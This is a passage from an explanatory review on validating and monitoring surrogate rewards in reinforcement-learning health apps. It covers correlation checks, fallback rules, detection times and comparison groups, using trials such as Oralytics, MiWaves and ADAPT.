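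4. Calculate honest confidence intervals. With five messages, a new policy agrees with only about a fifth of the log, so small gains may be impossible to detect.
5. Add up the delays: the wait for the proxy, the time to collect enough data and the wait for the true outcome.

Passing only qualifies a proxy for a live test. Lee and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, because a few messages and a single log are too little data to justify them.

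To test the first check, they built a simulation in which the proxy was certain to mislead. Five messages had true success rates from 10% to 30%. The proxy was each user's true outcome plus noise and a bonus that depended on the message, and the worst message got the largest bonus. The proxy's correlation with the outcome was +0.77 across users, because users who bought something scored higher than those who didn't, but −1.0 across messages.

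An agent that maximised this proxy would always send the worst message. Its success rate would be 10%, half the 20% from choosing at random and a third of the 30% from the best message. These losses depend on rates that the researchers chose, so they don't predict what a company would lose. The example is useful because it shows that the usual check, across users, would have approved the proxy.

Lee and colleagues also produced the failure with real data on seven types of forest. The agent guessed the type at each site, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence in each guess. They trained the classifier to give more weight to rare types, a common practice.

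| Extra weight on rare types | Correlation across guesses | True accuracy compared with the best single guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | 50% higher |
| Moderate | +0.21 | 27% lower |
| Strong | −0.82 | 83% lower |

At the moderate setting, the policy was already performing badly while the correlation was still positive. So a clearly negative correlation is a good reason to reject a proxy, but a weakly positive one is poor evidence that the proxy is safe.

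The later steps deal with other mistakes. In one simulation, two proxies favoured the same message, but the app recorded one for every user and the other for only 10%. They tied when the researchers analysed the whole log at once, but early in the replay the first was ahead by 50 percentage points. In another simulation, all users responded alike, yet a policy that chose a message for each user beat random choice by 11.6% because it had found a good message. On real data from a fashion retailer, one method gave a narrow confidence interval for the click rate, 0.00438 to 0.00474, that excluded the true value of 0.00420.

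Thumbtack's experience is suggestive at most. Across roughly five messages, its same-day proxy had a correlation of about −0.8 with purchases and other conversions after 30 days. With five messages, a rank correlation that low would occur by chance about once in 15 tries. A later test with a different proxy showed no overall business gain, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being too similar. They did not randomly assign users to agents with different proxies.

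The first check has limited use for an app that only decides whether to send a message. With two actions, the correlation can only be +1 or −1, so designers have to establish whether sending raises or lowers the true outcome. For the weak effect on doses in the family's example, establishing this takes about 43,000 decisions. The check would be more informative for apps that choose among a dozen kinds of message.

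### Monitoring and fallback rules

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes the systems used to detect problems during the trials of Oralytics and of MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use. Both teams sorted possible problems into three levels. Red problems harm participants or the trial's data, yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green problems need only a written record.

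Each system had fallback rules for yellow problems. If the Oralytics algorithm crashed, each phone used its most recently saved schedule, and if the algorithm couldn't create a schedule, it decided each prompt by coin toss. It also left faulty data out of its updates. The algorithm crashed twice, and the team had it running again the next day. In MiWaves, a mismatch in the participant list gave one person a decision meant for another, and the developers fixed the error within a day.

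These checks find software faults well, but they would catch a bad surrogate reward only if it led to extreme behaviour. The MiWaves system alerted staff if a user received prompts at more than 80% of decisions in a week. If a bad reward raised every user's prompt probability to 0.8, the highest the app allowed, about 45% of users would set off the alert in the first full week. A reward that led to a normal number of prompts at the wrong times would never set it off. Neither trial recorded an alert of this kind.

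A fallback rule also helps only if the version it restores is safe. If a weekly update fails in ADAPT, the system keeps the last version that passed its checks. That version learned from the same surrogate reward, so the rule offers no protection if the reward is wrong. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring the true outcome and keeping the previous system ready to take over.

### Measuring the true objective during the run

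Designers can detect any harmful error in the reward if they keep recording the true objective and the app still randomises some of its messages. Without randomisation, they can't tell whether the reward or something else caused a bad month. How long detection takes depends on the amount of noise and the length of the delay.

In the earlier example, a message calms the parent but reduces doses overall by 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting this harm takes about 21,400 decisions if the app sends the message half the time. The table assumes one decision a day and a two-week wait for the outcome.

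| Families using the app at once | Time to make enough decisions | Time until the harm is detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 500 | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 16 days |

With 25 families, detecting the harm would take much longer than the 14-week pilot, and nearly all of that time would be spent averaging out noise. With 10,000 families, nearly all of the detection time would be the wait for the outcome. Lee and colleagues likewise note that having more users receive their notifications makes smaller effects detectable but can't shorten that wait.

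The agent's own learning slows detection further. Once the agent sends a message 80% of the time, the analyst needs about 1.6 times as many decisions, because so few are made without one. At 90%, the highest probability that ADAPT allows, the factor is 2.8.

A separate comparison group, which never gets messages or gets them at random, checks the whole policy. A placebo group revealed that the arrhythmia drugs were killing people. The comparison can reveal harm from any cause, including those nobody thought to put in the graph. It also needs fewer people than testing one decision at a time. If daily steps vary between people with a standard deviation of 3,000, comparing two groups would detect a total effect of 525 steps a day with about 1,000 people instead of 90,000.

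Even so, small trials can detect only large harms this way. Splitting the 25 ADAPTS-HCT families into two groups would reliably detect only a loss in total doses of at least 1.1 standard deviations. In ADAPT, with 75 patients in each group, the smallest reliably detectable loss in total score is about 0.46 standard deviations, and the team would need the full 36 weeks of data to detect it. As in the Oralytics and ADAPT trials, such a comparison also can't show whether the reward or the messages are at fault.

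In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) accept that an online algorithm "can only be validated once the trial has completed". Oralytics therefore saved the raw brushing data separately from the surrogate reward, along with the probability of every prompt. Researchers can use these records to estimate when prompts improved brushing and compare the results with what the agent learned from its reward.

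For a small health app, the realistic time to correct a bad reward is between versions. Gazi and colleagues propose refitting the simulator after each deployment and using it to design the next one, although months or years may pass in between. The second version of HeartSteps rewarded its agent for steps in the next 30 minutes. For the third, the team is changing the target to how people feel about being active, because newer outside research suggests that this matters more for keeping up the habit. The change comes years after the team first chose step counts, and no alarm during a trial prompted it.
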